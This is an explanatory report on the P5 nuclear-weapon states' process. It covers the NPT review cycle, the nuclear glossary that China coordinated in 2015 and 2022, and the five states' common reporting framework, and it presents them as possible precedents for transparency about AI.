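# China's role in the P5 process: the nuclear glossary, treaty reporting and their lessons for AI transparency

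## The five nuclear-weapon states and the treaty review cycle

The P5 process is a series of informal meetings on nuclear matters among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the only five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They have met in this format since 2009 and have produced two written instruments, a glossary of nuclear terms and a set of common reporting headings. China coordinated the glossary, which the five published in 2015 and again in a second edition in 2022. The headings date from 2013, and each of the five uses them to report to the treaty's other members. Both instruments are modest, but China took part in both and led the work on one, in a field where governments guard their secrets closely. That makes them an obvious precedent for how transparency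 about artificial intelligence (AI) with China might start.

"P5" is a slight misnomer for the five nuclear-weapon states, because it normally means the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which happen to be the same states. Chandley (2015), in *Background Briefing*, a paper for the British American Security Information Council, points out that a permanent seat and nuclear-weapon status under the NPT have no legal connection. Some documents use "N5" instead, but "P5" remains the usual term.

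### The bargain

Under the NPT, a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament.

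That promise is in Article VI, which commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and specifies no number of warheads. It binds all parties, as the five pointed out in the statement they issued after their first meeting. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

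Inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their half of the treaty's bargain, but nobody has an equivalent right to check the five nuclear-weapon states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament commitments. Verification here means checking by others that a declaration is true or that a state is keeping an obligation. Without it, governments such as those of Ireland and the Philippines must judge whether the five are living up to Article VI mostly from what the five choose to disclose and what outside analysts can estimate. This explains most of the argument about reporting. Asking for regular written reports is the easiest remedy available, and these governments keep asking. In 2025 Ireland delivered a joint statement on transparency and accountability with the support of 58 states.

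States make such demands during the review cycle. Article VIII provides for a review of the treaty every five years, and the parties normally hold a Review Conference on that schedule. A Preparatory Committee, open to all parties, meets in the years before each conference. The parties try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it.

### What the 2010 Action Plan asks for

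The parties last produced a substantive final document in 2010. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) observed that the document's forward-looking conclusions and recommendations had consensus support, but its review of the previous five years did not. Those conclusions contain 64 numbered actions, known together as the 2010 Action Plan. Three of these actions concern reporting by the five nuclear-weapon states.

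- In Action 5 the parties called on the five to move faster on a list of disarmament steps, such as cutting stockpiles of all types, giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in military doctrine, reducing the risk of accidental use and increasing transparency. The five were to report on these steps to the Preparatory Committee in 2014.
- Action 20 applies to all parties, with or without nuclear weapons. They should submit regular reports on how they are carrying out the Action Plan and Article VI.
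- Action 21 encourages the five to agree on a standard reporting form and on how often to report, "for the purpose of voluntarily providing standard information without prejudice to national security".

The 2010 action plan uses weaker language for reporting than for transparency in general. In Action 2, as it appears in DFAT's *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan*, the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the text, all parties "commit" to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency. Action 21 contains only encouragement, qualified by two escape clauses. Reporting on the standard form is voluntary, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states may leave out whatever it judges harmful to its security. A state could submit a page of generalities and still comply. Chandley also criticized the plan as a whole for its lack of timelines, which left the parties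 to argue over how much progress would be enough.

Action 21 describes the standard form as a confidence-building measure. In arms control, this means a step, usually voluntary, that reduces mistrust or misreading between states without limiting their forces. Whether a report does that depends on its contents, and a nuclear-weapon state can be open about two quite different things.

Transparency of intentions means disclosing what the weapons are for, when the state would use them and whether it pledges not to use them first. Transparency of capabilities means disclosing the numbers, types, locations or production of weapons. A statement of intentions gives an adversary little to target, but outsiders cannot check it and a government can quickly reverse it. Inspectors or satellite images could provide evidence for or against a warhead count, and for the same reason a state with a small arsenal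 may think it dangerous to publish one. The five states made a similar distinction in 2009, when they spoke of sharing information about their "doctrines and capabilities". Neither kind of transparency amounts to verification, and a state can change its policy on either. In a March 2026 speech, for example, the French president announced both a larger arsenal and a change of policy on publishing stockpile figures.

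### Three conferences without a final document

The 2010 wording still applies because the parties have failed three times to replace it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

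The third failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. The American delegation insisted on a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had dropped earlier language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the eight-page text forward for adoption. Negotiators had already cut a direct call on Washington and Moscow to start work on a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their strategic arsenals until it expired in February, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

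Observers disagree about what went wrong. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that review conferences should stop focusing on such issues. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five experts' views, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment blames a longer process of fragmentation, caused mainly by discord among Russia, the United States and China. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement, with 2026, when the five nuclear-weapon states were divided among themselves.

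These readings can be combined, since the dispute that blocked agreement each time was regional and involved at least one of the five. In these accounts, reporting did not cause any of the conferences to fail, but without a consensus outcome there was no agreement on reporting either. Between conferences, none of the Preparatory Committee's sessions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 agreed on a substantive outcome. A 2025 draft decision to make the review process more interactive, efficient and transparent also failed to find consensus. In 2023 Russia and Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary, which was left out of the official documents.

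### How the P5 process works

The P5 process grew out of a narrower British proposal. On 5 February 2008 Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that his country was willing to host a technical conference of the five states' nuclear laboratories on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. Browne hoped that working together on hard technical problems would build confidence and so help further reductions, though he added that this should not undermine the credibility of existing deterrents. Diplomacy also influenced the timing. The 2005 Review Conference had ended without agreement, and the five wanted to avoid a second failure in 2010, according to Hoell and Persbo's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), a European Leadership Network study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts.

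By the time the five states met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, most participants were policy officials and the agenda had widened. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) reprints the joint statement and its successors. The statement covers verification, strategic stability, nuclear accidents, voluntary transparency and the sharing of definitions of nuclear terminology, which was the origin of the glossary. Chandley describes the meeting as uncomfortable, with some participants more forthcoming than others about doctrine and capability. France, Britain and the United States agreed to respond jointly to nuclear weapons accidents, but China and Russia felt unable to. Chandley's source for this is a leaked American embassy cable, which suggests that the five publish little themselves.

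The P5 process has no secretariat and no founding treaty. The five states act by consensus, so they issue nothing jointly unless all of them accept it. One state serves as coordinator, or chair, for a term and then hands over to another. The coordinator organises any formal conference and keeps work moving between conferences. Senior officials usually meet on the margins of the Preparatory Committee and of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Ambassadors meet in Geneva when the coordinator calls them together, and in Vienna the British ambassador started monthly dinners on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Expert working groups handle particular subjects. Heads of state have never taken part.

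The five divided the early work by subject. China led the work on the glossary, for which the five approved a working group in Paris in 2011 and agreed on a work plan in Washington in 2012. France led the search for a common approach to reporting, according to the 2013 joint statement from Geneva. Britain led on verification, drawing on a research project with Norway, and since becoming chair in September 2025 it has also led exchanges on nuclear doctrine. In 2012 the United States briefed the other four on its work at the Nevada National Security Site, the former test site, and showed them the State Department centre that handles arms control notifications.

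Outsiders have mostly been unimpressed. Chandley called progress "slow and non-transparent". Browne himself wrote in the preface to Hoell and Persbo's study that he had come to call the process "a cartel" because he was disappointed at the lack of movement on multilateral disarmament. Hoell and Persbo are kinder, pointing out that the five have briefed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, since 2015, and that they began doing so at the group's request. An ambassador from one of the five told them that the purpose had shifted from disarmament verification to building trust and transparency, both among the five and with everyone else. That is a fair description of the glossary and the reports, but it is a considerable retreat from having laboratories work out how to verify the dismantlement of a warhead.

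### China's turns in the chair, and the process today

China first hosted the formal conference in Beijing in 2014, after Britain, France, the United States and Russia had each hosted. London followed in 2015 and Washington in 2016. Then relations among the five deteriorated. France was due to host in 2017 but did not, Russia did not convene a conference in 2018, and the five stayed in contact only at lower levels.

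China revived the process after becoming coordinator in July 2018. By December it had convened two rounds of ambassadors' consultations in Geneva, along with a meeting of heads of delegation and a dialogue on nuclear doctrines in New York. On 30 January 2019 it hosted the first formal conference since 2016, again in Beijing, where the five states agreed on a five-point work plan for the coming Review Conference. Hoell and Persbo call this the process's first formal work plan. Britain took over as coordinator later that year.

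China's most recent term as coordinator, from August 2024 to August 2025, left a thinner public record, mainly a short Chinese press release about an expert-level meeting on nuclear doctrines in Dubai on 4 December 2024. The difference probably reflects relations among the five states more than China's effort. The five issued joint positions regularly until 2016 but have largely been unable to since. Their last joint statement was in January 2022, when their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

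Britain chaired the P5 process from September 2025 and had convened two meetings by the time it reported to the 2026 Review Conference. France took over in September 2026, as the two governments confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026). The French foreign minister had set out an agenda in April: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability.

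The five have met at least once under France's chairmanship, in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. They did not publicise the meeting, but *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported it, citing anonymous diplomats. None of the five governments had described its content or outcome when the article appeared. Access to nuclear sites remains a sensitive subject. In the same week, CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to Chinese and American weapons laboratories, and senior Chinese officials denied it three days later. Meanwhile, an American official publicly repeated the accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test in June 2020.

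A three-country dialogue may now compete with the P5 process. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration agreeing to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Britain and France were not part of it, although the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that their participation might help win China's cooperation.

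## The glossary of nuclear terms that China coordinated

Chinese specialists had already helped to write one nuclear glossary before the five states began theirs. In 2008 American and Chinese scientists published the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which lists about 1,000 terms. The Americans were members of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Their counterparts, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, worked from the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, a centre of Chinese nuclear weapons design. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, funded the project.

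According to the National Academies, discussions between the two countries often suffered because specialists on each side did not fully understand the other's technical terms. Translation alone would not solve this, since each country attached its own assumptions to the words. The scientists therefore planned to agree on equivalents for all 1,000 or so terms but define only about 100. They gave themselves 18 months from mid-2007, with two joint meetings to discuss the terms and another in the United States to finalise the text.

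The words "safety" and "security" illustrate the difficulty of matching nuclear terms across languages. In English, nuclear safety means preventing accidents and nuclear security means preventing theft and sabotage. Ordinary Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and ordinary Russian uses *bezopasnost*, so an interpreter who missed the distinction could render a discussion of terrorists as one about reactor accidents. The later P5 Glossary has a chapter on the two subjects. For security, the chapter's Chinese title uses a separate word, *anbao*, and its Russian title adds the adjective "physical".

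### From London to the first edition

The National Academies credit this project with leading to the P5 Glossary. They have an interest in saying so, but the link is plausible. The Atomic Energy Press, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, published the 2008 volume in Beijing, and the same press appears to have published the P5 Glossary seven years later.

The diplomats took longer than the scientists had. About three years passed between the London meeting, where the five first raised the idea, and the work plan of 2012. The working group then met three times in Beijing, on 27 and 28 September 2012, 26 and 27 September 2013, and 10 and 11 September 2014. Experts stayed in touch between meetings. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) appeared in April 2015, with every entry in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The Permanent Mission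 of China to the United Nations sent it to that year's Review Conference on behalf of all five, with a diplomatic note, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015).

The first edition has 227 terms, and the working group spent six days in formal session. That comes to nearly 40 terms a day, in four languages, under a rule that let any of the five states block an entry. The experts must have settled most of the text by correspondence or taken it from existing documents, and there is plenty of evidence for the latter.

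### The second edition

At their Beijing conference in January 2019, the five decided to start a second phase. The working group met in Beijing the following month, and again in August and December. It held its fourth meeting in London in February 2020 and finished the text in 2021. In a working paper dated 31 December 2021, the P5 (2021) submitted what they called the 2022 edition to the Review Conference, which the pandemic had already delayed. The conference was due to open four days later, but governments postponed it again, to August 2022. China's mission again made the submission although France was coordinating the wider process, so China's lead on the glossary did not depend on holding the chair.

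The five states changed how they described China's lead. In the 2015 foreword, they wrote that the group had worked "under the leadership of the People's Republic of China". In the foreword to the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), they wrote that the same years of work took place "with China coordinating the joint efforts of all P5 members". The Chinese, French and Russian texts changed in the same way, and neither foreword explains why. Perhaps by 2021 some of the other four no longer wanted to sign a sentence about Chinese leadership.

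In the 2015 foreword, the P5 said they intended to "revise and update" the glossary as appropriate, but in the 2022 foreword they said they intended only to continue discussing the topics in it.

### Why China took the job

In both forewords, the five states explained the glossary's purpose but not why China led the work. They wanted to increase understanding and confidence among themselves and make discussions with states without nuclear weapons easier. They also presented the glossary as a step towards carrying out Action 5 of the 2010 Action Plan. These aims would have applied equally if Britain or Russia had led the work.

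The rest of the explanation is inference. China's scientists had just spent a year and a half on the same kind of work. China also had more to gain than most from an agreed translation, because the vocabulary of nuclear arms control developed in English and Russian, over decades of negotiation between Washington and Moscow in which China took no part.

Secrecy was probably another reason for China to lead on the glossary. Other subjects that the five states divided among themselves were more awkward for a government that keeps its weapons numbers secret. The state leading on reporting had to ask what each state would disclose, and the state leading on verification had to consider inspectors. Defining a ballistic missile doesn't reveal how many a country has, so China could host foreign experts every year and deliver a finished product without disclosing anything about its own arsenal.

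### What is in the two books

The first edition has six chapters and a long appendix. The arms control and disarmament chapter has 15 entries and the nuclear testing chapter has 25, which leaves 187 of the 227 terms for everything else. Judging by page counts, most of these concern non-proliferation, which takes up 103 of the 182 pages in the six chapters, or 57 per cent. Those pages mainly cover treaties, IAEA safeguards (the agency's system of inspections and accounting) and the bookkeeping of nuclear material. These are largely obligations of states without nuclear weapons, rather than of the five states that wrote the glossary.

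| Chapter | Pages, 2015 edition | Entries, 2022 edition | 2022 entries with a named outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control and disarmament | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Nuclear testing and monitoring | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Production of nuclear material | 24 | 7 | 4 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 103 | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 10 | 7 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | within non-proliferation | 12 | 0 |
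| Appendix | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 214 | 60 | 27 |

The second edition has 60 entries, all of which seem to be new. Its English, French and Russian forewords refer to 60 new terms, which could mean 60 in addition to the old ones, but the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total, which matches a count of the entries. Both descriptions are correct only if every entry is new. None of the 60 is among the first 55 entries of the 2015 edition, which cover all of arms control and testing and the start of the chapter on materials.

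Despite its title, the 2022 edition is a supplement to the earlier one. It includes "detonator" and "nuclear warhead dismantlement" but not "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear disarmament".

### The vocabulary of an inspection

The glossary's first edition already had a 24-page section on verification, monitoring and inspection inside the non-proliferation chapter, although the P5 Working Group describes the 2022 chapter with the same title as new. The subject did change, since several of the new entries are explicitly about arms control, meaning checks that nuclear-weapon states might one day carry out on each other.

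The terms describe related parts of an inspection. If two states agree to let inspectors confirm that a warhead has been dismantled, the inspectors need evidence that the container in front of them holds a real warhead, but the host will not let them see the design. A *tag* identifies the container, and a *seal* shows whether anyone has opened it. The *chain of custody* is the series of procedures that track the container from one stage to the next. When the inspectors take measurements, an *information barrier*, which can be equipment, procedures or both, holds back classified details while letting through what the inspection needs.

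Both sides must also trust the measuring equipment. The host carries out *equipment certification* to satisfy itself that the device is safe, has no hidden capabilities and will not leak secrets. The inspectors carry out *equipment authentication* to satisfy themselves that the host has not tampered with the device and that its readings are true. They can then reach a *confirmation of item*, a judgment that the object matches what the host declared.

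"Authentication" and "certification" are easy to confuse even in English, but they are safeguards for different parties, so a negotiator who mixed them up would ask for the wrong one. China and the other four states have at least agreed on what to call the steps, though this falls far short of the joint laboratory work that Britain first proposed. None of the 12 entries in this chapter names an outside source.

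### Some definitions and where they came from

The entries closest to disarmament and transparency are short.

- *De-target* (2022): a risk reduction measure in which missile systems "are not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime".
- *Nuclear declaratory policy* (2022): "Policy related to nuclear forces that is promulgated through public statements and documents."
- *Nuclear warhead dismantlement* (2022): the "process of disassembling a nuclear warhead into separate parts", including the separation of the high explosives from the nuclear material.
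- *Transparency measure* (2022): a "voluntary or agreed rule or measure" for giving information on "plans, activities or capabilities", in order to improve predictability, confidence, trust and security.
- *Nuclear disarmament* (2015): the process leading to "a world without nuclear weapons", together with "any measure contributing hereto". The term may also refer to the end state, after states have eliminated the weapons.

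Each of these definitions gives states wide latitude. De-targeting covers only missiles aimed at national territory, which leaves out bombs carried by aircraft and missiles aimed at ships at sea. It applies only in peacetime, and outsiders cannot check which coordinates a missile holds. Disclosing either plans or capabilities counts as a transparency measure, so a government can qualify by explaining its doctrine without publishing any numbers. The definition of disarmament is broad enough that it could arguably include writing a glossary.

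The drafters borrowed most heavily in the civilian chapters. Of the 60 entries in the 2022 edition, 25 cite IAEA documents, mostly the agency's own glossaries of safeguards, safety and nuclear security. Two more, on types of reactor, cite the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The drafters named no sources in the opening chapters of the 2015 edition, but some are easy to recognise. The definition of "source material" includes whatever the IAEA's Board of Governors "shall from time to time determine", a phrase from the agency's statute. The entries on test monitoring describe the test ban treaty organisation's seismic stations, its data centre in Vienna and the bulletins its analysts produce.

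The missile terms come from different sources. In both editions, the descriptions of launchers, reentry vehicles and missile stages closely follow the wording of New START and earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow. For instance, an "ICBM launcher" is a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM" (intercontinental ballistic missile). China has never joined any of those treaties, but it has now endorsed a Chinese text of the part of their vocabulary that describes hardware.

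Borrowing existing definitions made the glossary easier to translate and agree on. Chinese, French and Russian are official languages of the IAEA, so its documents often come with translations that governments already use. Rewriting the definition of spent reactor fuel would have given the five states one more thing to disagree about. However, a borrowed definition shows only that the five can agree on what they had already accepted elsewhere.

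### Where the four languages part ways

For a project about shared meaning, some of the differences between the language versions are awkward.

The English, Chinese and French definitions of nuclear declaratory policy cover policy related to nuclear forces, while the Russian definition covers policy related to the *use* of nuclear forces. A public promise to keep an arsenal below a certain size clearly fits the first three definitions, but fits the Russian one only on a broad reading.

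The glossary's English and Chinese definitions of a decoupled explosion also differ. Such an explosion is set off in an underground cavity, which reduces the shock passing into the surrounding rock and weakens the signal that seismic stations record. The English definition requires only that the cavity be large enough to have this effect, while the Chinese one also requires that someone chose to use the cavity in order to weaken the signal. A government suspected of a hidden test could therefore accept the physical facts but deny that it meant to weaken the signal. The difference matters because the United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020.

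"Nuclear stockpile stewardship" is a science-based programme to keep a country's warheads safe, secure and effective without test explosions. In three of the languages, the term could apply to any country's programme, but the French heading calls it an American programme and leaves its name in English. In several 2022 entries where the English refers to an international "arrangement", the French also adds that the arrangement is not legally binding.

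These could be mistakes, or compromises that someone insisted on. The forewords list the meeting dates but not the arguments, and they do not make any one language authoritative.

### The terms that are missing

Both editions have a section on strategic policy, where a reader would look for the ideas that divide the five states. In 2015 it had one entry, nuclear parity. In 2022 the working group added de-targeting, declaratory policy and positive security assurances, which are promises to help a state without nuclear weapons if someone attacks or threatens it with them. The terms "deterrence", "strategic stability", "no first use" and "deployed warhead" do not appear anywhere in the 2022 edition or in the arms control chapter of the 2015 edition.

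All four are common words in the five states' own policies, and each is hard to define without taking a side.

*Deterrence* is usually *weishe* in Chinese, a word that can also suggest coercion. To agree on a definition, the five states would have to decide whether deterrence includes frightening an opponent into giving way. *Strategic stability* roughly means that no state has a reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, but the five disagree about what upsets it. Russia and China, for example, point to American missile defences. *No first use* is a pledge that China makes unconditionally and the other four do not. To define it, the group would have had to decide, for example, whether preparing to launch on warning of an attack is compatible with the pledge.

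Of the terms the glossary leaves out, *deployed warhead* matters most for counting weapons. American and Russian missiles carry warheads in peacetime, and the two countries counted them for New START. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads in storage, apart from its missiles. A definition that required a warhead to be mounted on a missile would give China a very low count, while one that included warheads stored near their launchers might give a much higher one. Because the glossary omits the term, the five states did not have to argue over its definition.

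The chapter on testing has a similar gap. The 2015 edition defines atmospheric, underground and underwater tests, and distinguishes a test in a horizontal tunnel from one in a vertical shaft. It has no entry for "nuclear test", even though it defines an atmospheric nuclear test as a nuclear test conducted above ground or above water. The chapter does not address whether an experiment with a very small nuclear yield counts as a test, which is the question behind some of the most serious accusations among the five. The four terms that the group added in 2022 all concern the location, time and size of seismic events.

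The glossary covers transparency better. The 2022 edition has entries for both "transparency measure" and "information exchange", and it limits the second to an "agreed, reciprocal disclosure of information" between states. This usefully separates exchanges from voluntary disclosure. A government that chooses to publish a report has taken a transparency measure, and nobody has to disclose anything in return.

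It is unclear who kept the difficult terms out. Any of the five states could have objected under the consensus rule, and the forewords do not show whether anybody proposed the terms. The group agreed most readily on hardware, materials and procedures, and least on when and why a state would use its weapons.

### No legal or political commitment

Both editions carry a nearly identical disclaimer. The glossary has no legal status and does not change the meaning of any term in any international agreement, international commitment or national law. Terms may mean something else in other contexts. Nobody should read the definitions as committing any country, or the five together, "in any legally or politically binding way" to a position in discussions of existing or future agreements.

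The five ruled out even a political commitment, which no court could enforce but which governments still expect each other to keep. The 2010 Action Plan is a commitment of this kind. A Chinese or American delegate can use a glossary definition in one meeting and reject it in the next without breaking any commitment. The five also did not promise to use the definitions in their own reports to the treaty's members.

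The disclaimer is probably one reason the exercise succeeded. In an arms treaty, a definition determines which missiles a state must count and sometimes which ones it must destroy, so lawyers and generals fight over every word. The five states could be more relaxed about the glossary because its definitions had no such consequences. For the same reason, their agreement on a definition in the glossary is weak evidence that they would accept it in a treaty.

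### One definition at work

The shared definition of "nuclear arms reduction" in the 2015 edition leaves much open. The P5 Working Group defines the term as a decrease in the number of a state's "deployed and/or non-deployed, strategic and/or nonstrategic warheads" and/or of the launchers and delivery vehicles "dedicated to nuclear weapon delivery".

Suppose State A reports to a Review Conference that it has carried out nuclear arms reductions as the P5 Glossary defines them. The definition contains "and/or" three times, and each one can mean one item, the other, or both. If the adjectives apply to launchers as well as warheads, the definition allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, and a decrease under any one of them counts as a reduction. State A might have done the following.

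| State A's strategic warheads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 300 | 250 | −50 |
| In storage | 100 | 230 | +130 |
| Total | 400 | 480 | +80 |

It took 50 warheads off its missiles and put them in storage, then built 80 more and stored those too. Its arsenal has grown by a fifth, but its declaration is true because it has reduced its deployed strategic warheads.

Even if State A specifies that it means deployed strategic warheads, it still has not explained how it counts them. If it keeps warheads in a depot a few kilometres from their launchers, it can call them deployed or stored, since the arms control chapter does not define either term. The ambiguity is greater for aircraft. Under New START, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. With 20 bombers that can each carry 10 weapons, State A could report 20 warheads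 or 200, depending on the counting rule.

The word "dedicated" leaves another gap, because some missiles and many aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons and so, on a strict reading, are not dedicated to nuclear delivery. State A could retire ten missiles that carry only nuclear weapons, deploy thirty that can carry either, and claim a reduction in launchers.

If State A reports that it dismantled the warheads, the 2022 definition requires it to have separated the explosives from the nuclear material. The definition does not require State A to destroy any of the parts or give up the plutonium, so it could build the warheads again. The declaration also needs no starting date or figures, and it gives nobody a right to check it.

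Under the definition, a reduction requires the number of something to fall, which excludes promises of future cuts, smaller budgets and more restrained doctrines. Other governments can also draw questions from the definition. An Irish diplomat could ask State A whether it means deployed or stored warheads, and strategic or shorter-range ones, using terms that State A has itself approved. But an answer would depend on State A's goodwill, and comparing it with another state's answer would require counting rules that the five have not written.

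### The argument over its value

Critics of the glossary complain that the five states borrowed much of it, that it has little to do with disarmament, and that it distracted from the reductions they had promised. Officials who defend it reply that somebody has to do the technical work of narrowing differences of interpretation before serious negotiations can begin.

The charge of borrowing is accurate for the civilian half of the glossary. It is weaker for the verification chapter, where the group cites no sources and the terms are specific enough to be useful. The critics have the stronger case on disarmament, at least for the first edition, where only 15 of 227 terms cover arms control and disarmament. The second edition does better, with 21 of its 60 entries (35 per cent) in the chapters on arms control and verification, although these include the weapons terms "detonator" and "high explosive".

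The charge of distraction is harder to judge. The working group met seven times in eight years, and it seems unlikely that any of the five states would have scrapped warheads if the group had not met. The critics have a stronger case about presentation. When the five submitted the glossary as "an important step" under Action 5, they quoted only the item on transparency and mutual confidence. The glossary gave them something to show at two Review Conferences where they had little to report on the other items, such as cuts in stockpiles.

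The officials' reply describes some entries well. Specialists who have agreed on the difference between authenticating a device and certifying it can help their negotiators avoid misunderstandings. The scientists made much the same case for their own glossary in 2008, and they had no disarmament record to defend. But the reply does not fit the entry for "nuclear arms reduction", where the drafters avoided choosing between interpretations by including all of them in the definition.

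## The common reporting framework and how the five states fill it in

While China's working group was settling definitions, the five states were also negotiating over their reports. Action 21 had encouraged them to agree on a "standard reporting form", but they settled for a list of shared headings. The wording changed across their joint statements, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. In Washington in June 2012 they "considered proposals for a standard reporting form". In Geneva in April 2013 they discussed "an approach to reporting" and resolved to continue under French leadership. In Beijing a year later they welcomed their consensus on "a reporting framework", without explaining why they had dropped the word "form".

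According to the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, the five states adopted the format in 2013. They must have done so after April, because they were still working on it in Geneva that month. They introduced their finished reports to one another in Beijing on 14 and 15 April 2014 and submitted them to the Preparatory Committee, which opened in New York on 28 April. The five reports have consecutive UN document numbers, with China's first, in *National reports submitted to the 2014 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a list kept by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

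### The headings

*Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell 2026), a study for the British American Security Information Council, describes a framework of four sections. The first three follow the main subjects of the treaty, and the fourth is for anything else a state has done to carry out or strengthen it.

- **Disarmament:** national security policies, doctrine and activities associated with nuclear weapons; nuclear weapons, arms control (including disarmament) and verification; transparency and confidence-building measures; other related issues.
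- **Non-proliferation:** subjects such as IAEA safeguards, export controls, nuclear security and nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- **Peaceful uses:** subjects such as the promotion of civilian nuclear energy, technical assistance through the IAEA, and nuclear safety.

The framework lists subjects to report on but contains no specific questions. A state does not have to give numbers, use a particular unit or date its figures. It can cover verification by describing its past experience with inspectors, without letting any in. No one outside the five is responsible for checking the reports. In Action 21, as the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative later recalled, the parties invited the UN Secretary-General to set up a public repository for the reports, but this only involves filing them.

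The report that France (2014) submitted illustrates what the headings allow. Under nuclear weapons and arms control, France reported fewer than 300 warheads, all deployed, and listed four missile submarines and two types of aircraft. It also reported that workers had dismantled 4,000 diffusers and 1,200 km of piping at the old enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. It put the cost of decommissioning its weapons-material plants at €6 billion, of which it had already spent €2 billion.

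France did not give the weight of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it still held. It wrote that it had dismantled all its retired weapons but did not say how many. Its figures were most exact for things it no longer had. According to *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026), this is common enough that some analysts recommend it as a first step, because a government may find it easier to start with historical information and build a habit of openness from there.

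### The forms that other governments proposed

Governments without nuclear weapons had been asking for numbers since before the five began their talks. In 2008 Japan proposed that the five report their cuts in warheads, delivery systems and supporting infrastructure; their progress on dismantlement; and their production and disposal of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs). In 2010 Australia and New Zealand proposed four categories of reporting: doctrine, fissile material policy, numbers of warheads and delivery vehicles, and reductions in both strategic and tactical weapons.

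The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which then had ten members, including Japan, Australia, Germany and Mexico, turned these ideas into a detailed form. It gave the draft to the five states in June 2011, a year before they began discussing a form of their own, and published it the following April as an annex to *Transparency of nuclear weapons* (2012). The five do not seem to have engaged with it. Japan's foreign ministry said in May 2012 that it had received no comments from them about using the form, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Discussion on nuclear disarmament begins at NPT Preparatory Committee* (2012).

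Set beside the initiative's fields, the framework looks like this.

| Subject | Initiative's proposals, 2011–2012 | Where it falls in the common framework |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Quantity, types and status | Nuclear weapons, arms control and verification |
| Delivery systems | Quantity, types and status | Nuclear weapons, arms control and verification |
| Fissile material | Quantity | Nuclear weapons, arms control and verification |
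| Dismantlement | Weapons and delivery systems dismantled | Nuclear weapons, arms control and verification |
| Doctrine | Role of nuclear weapons in security concepts, doctrines and policies | National security policies, doctrine and activities |

A single heading of the framework covers four of the five subjects, so a state can write a few paragraphs about one of them and nothing about the other three. The two approaches are most similar on doctrine, the subject the five states are generally most willing to discuss. But even the initiative's form would have produced only declarations, with no means of checking them.

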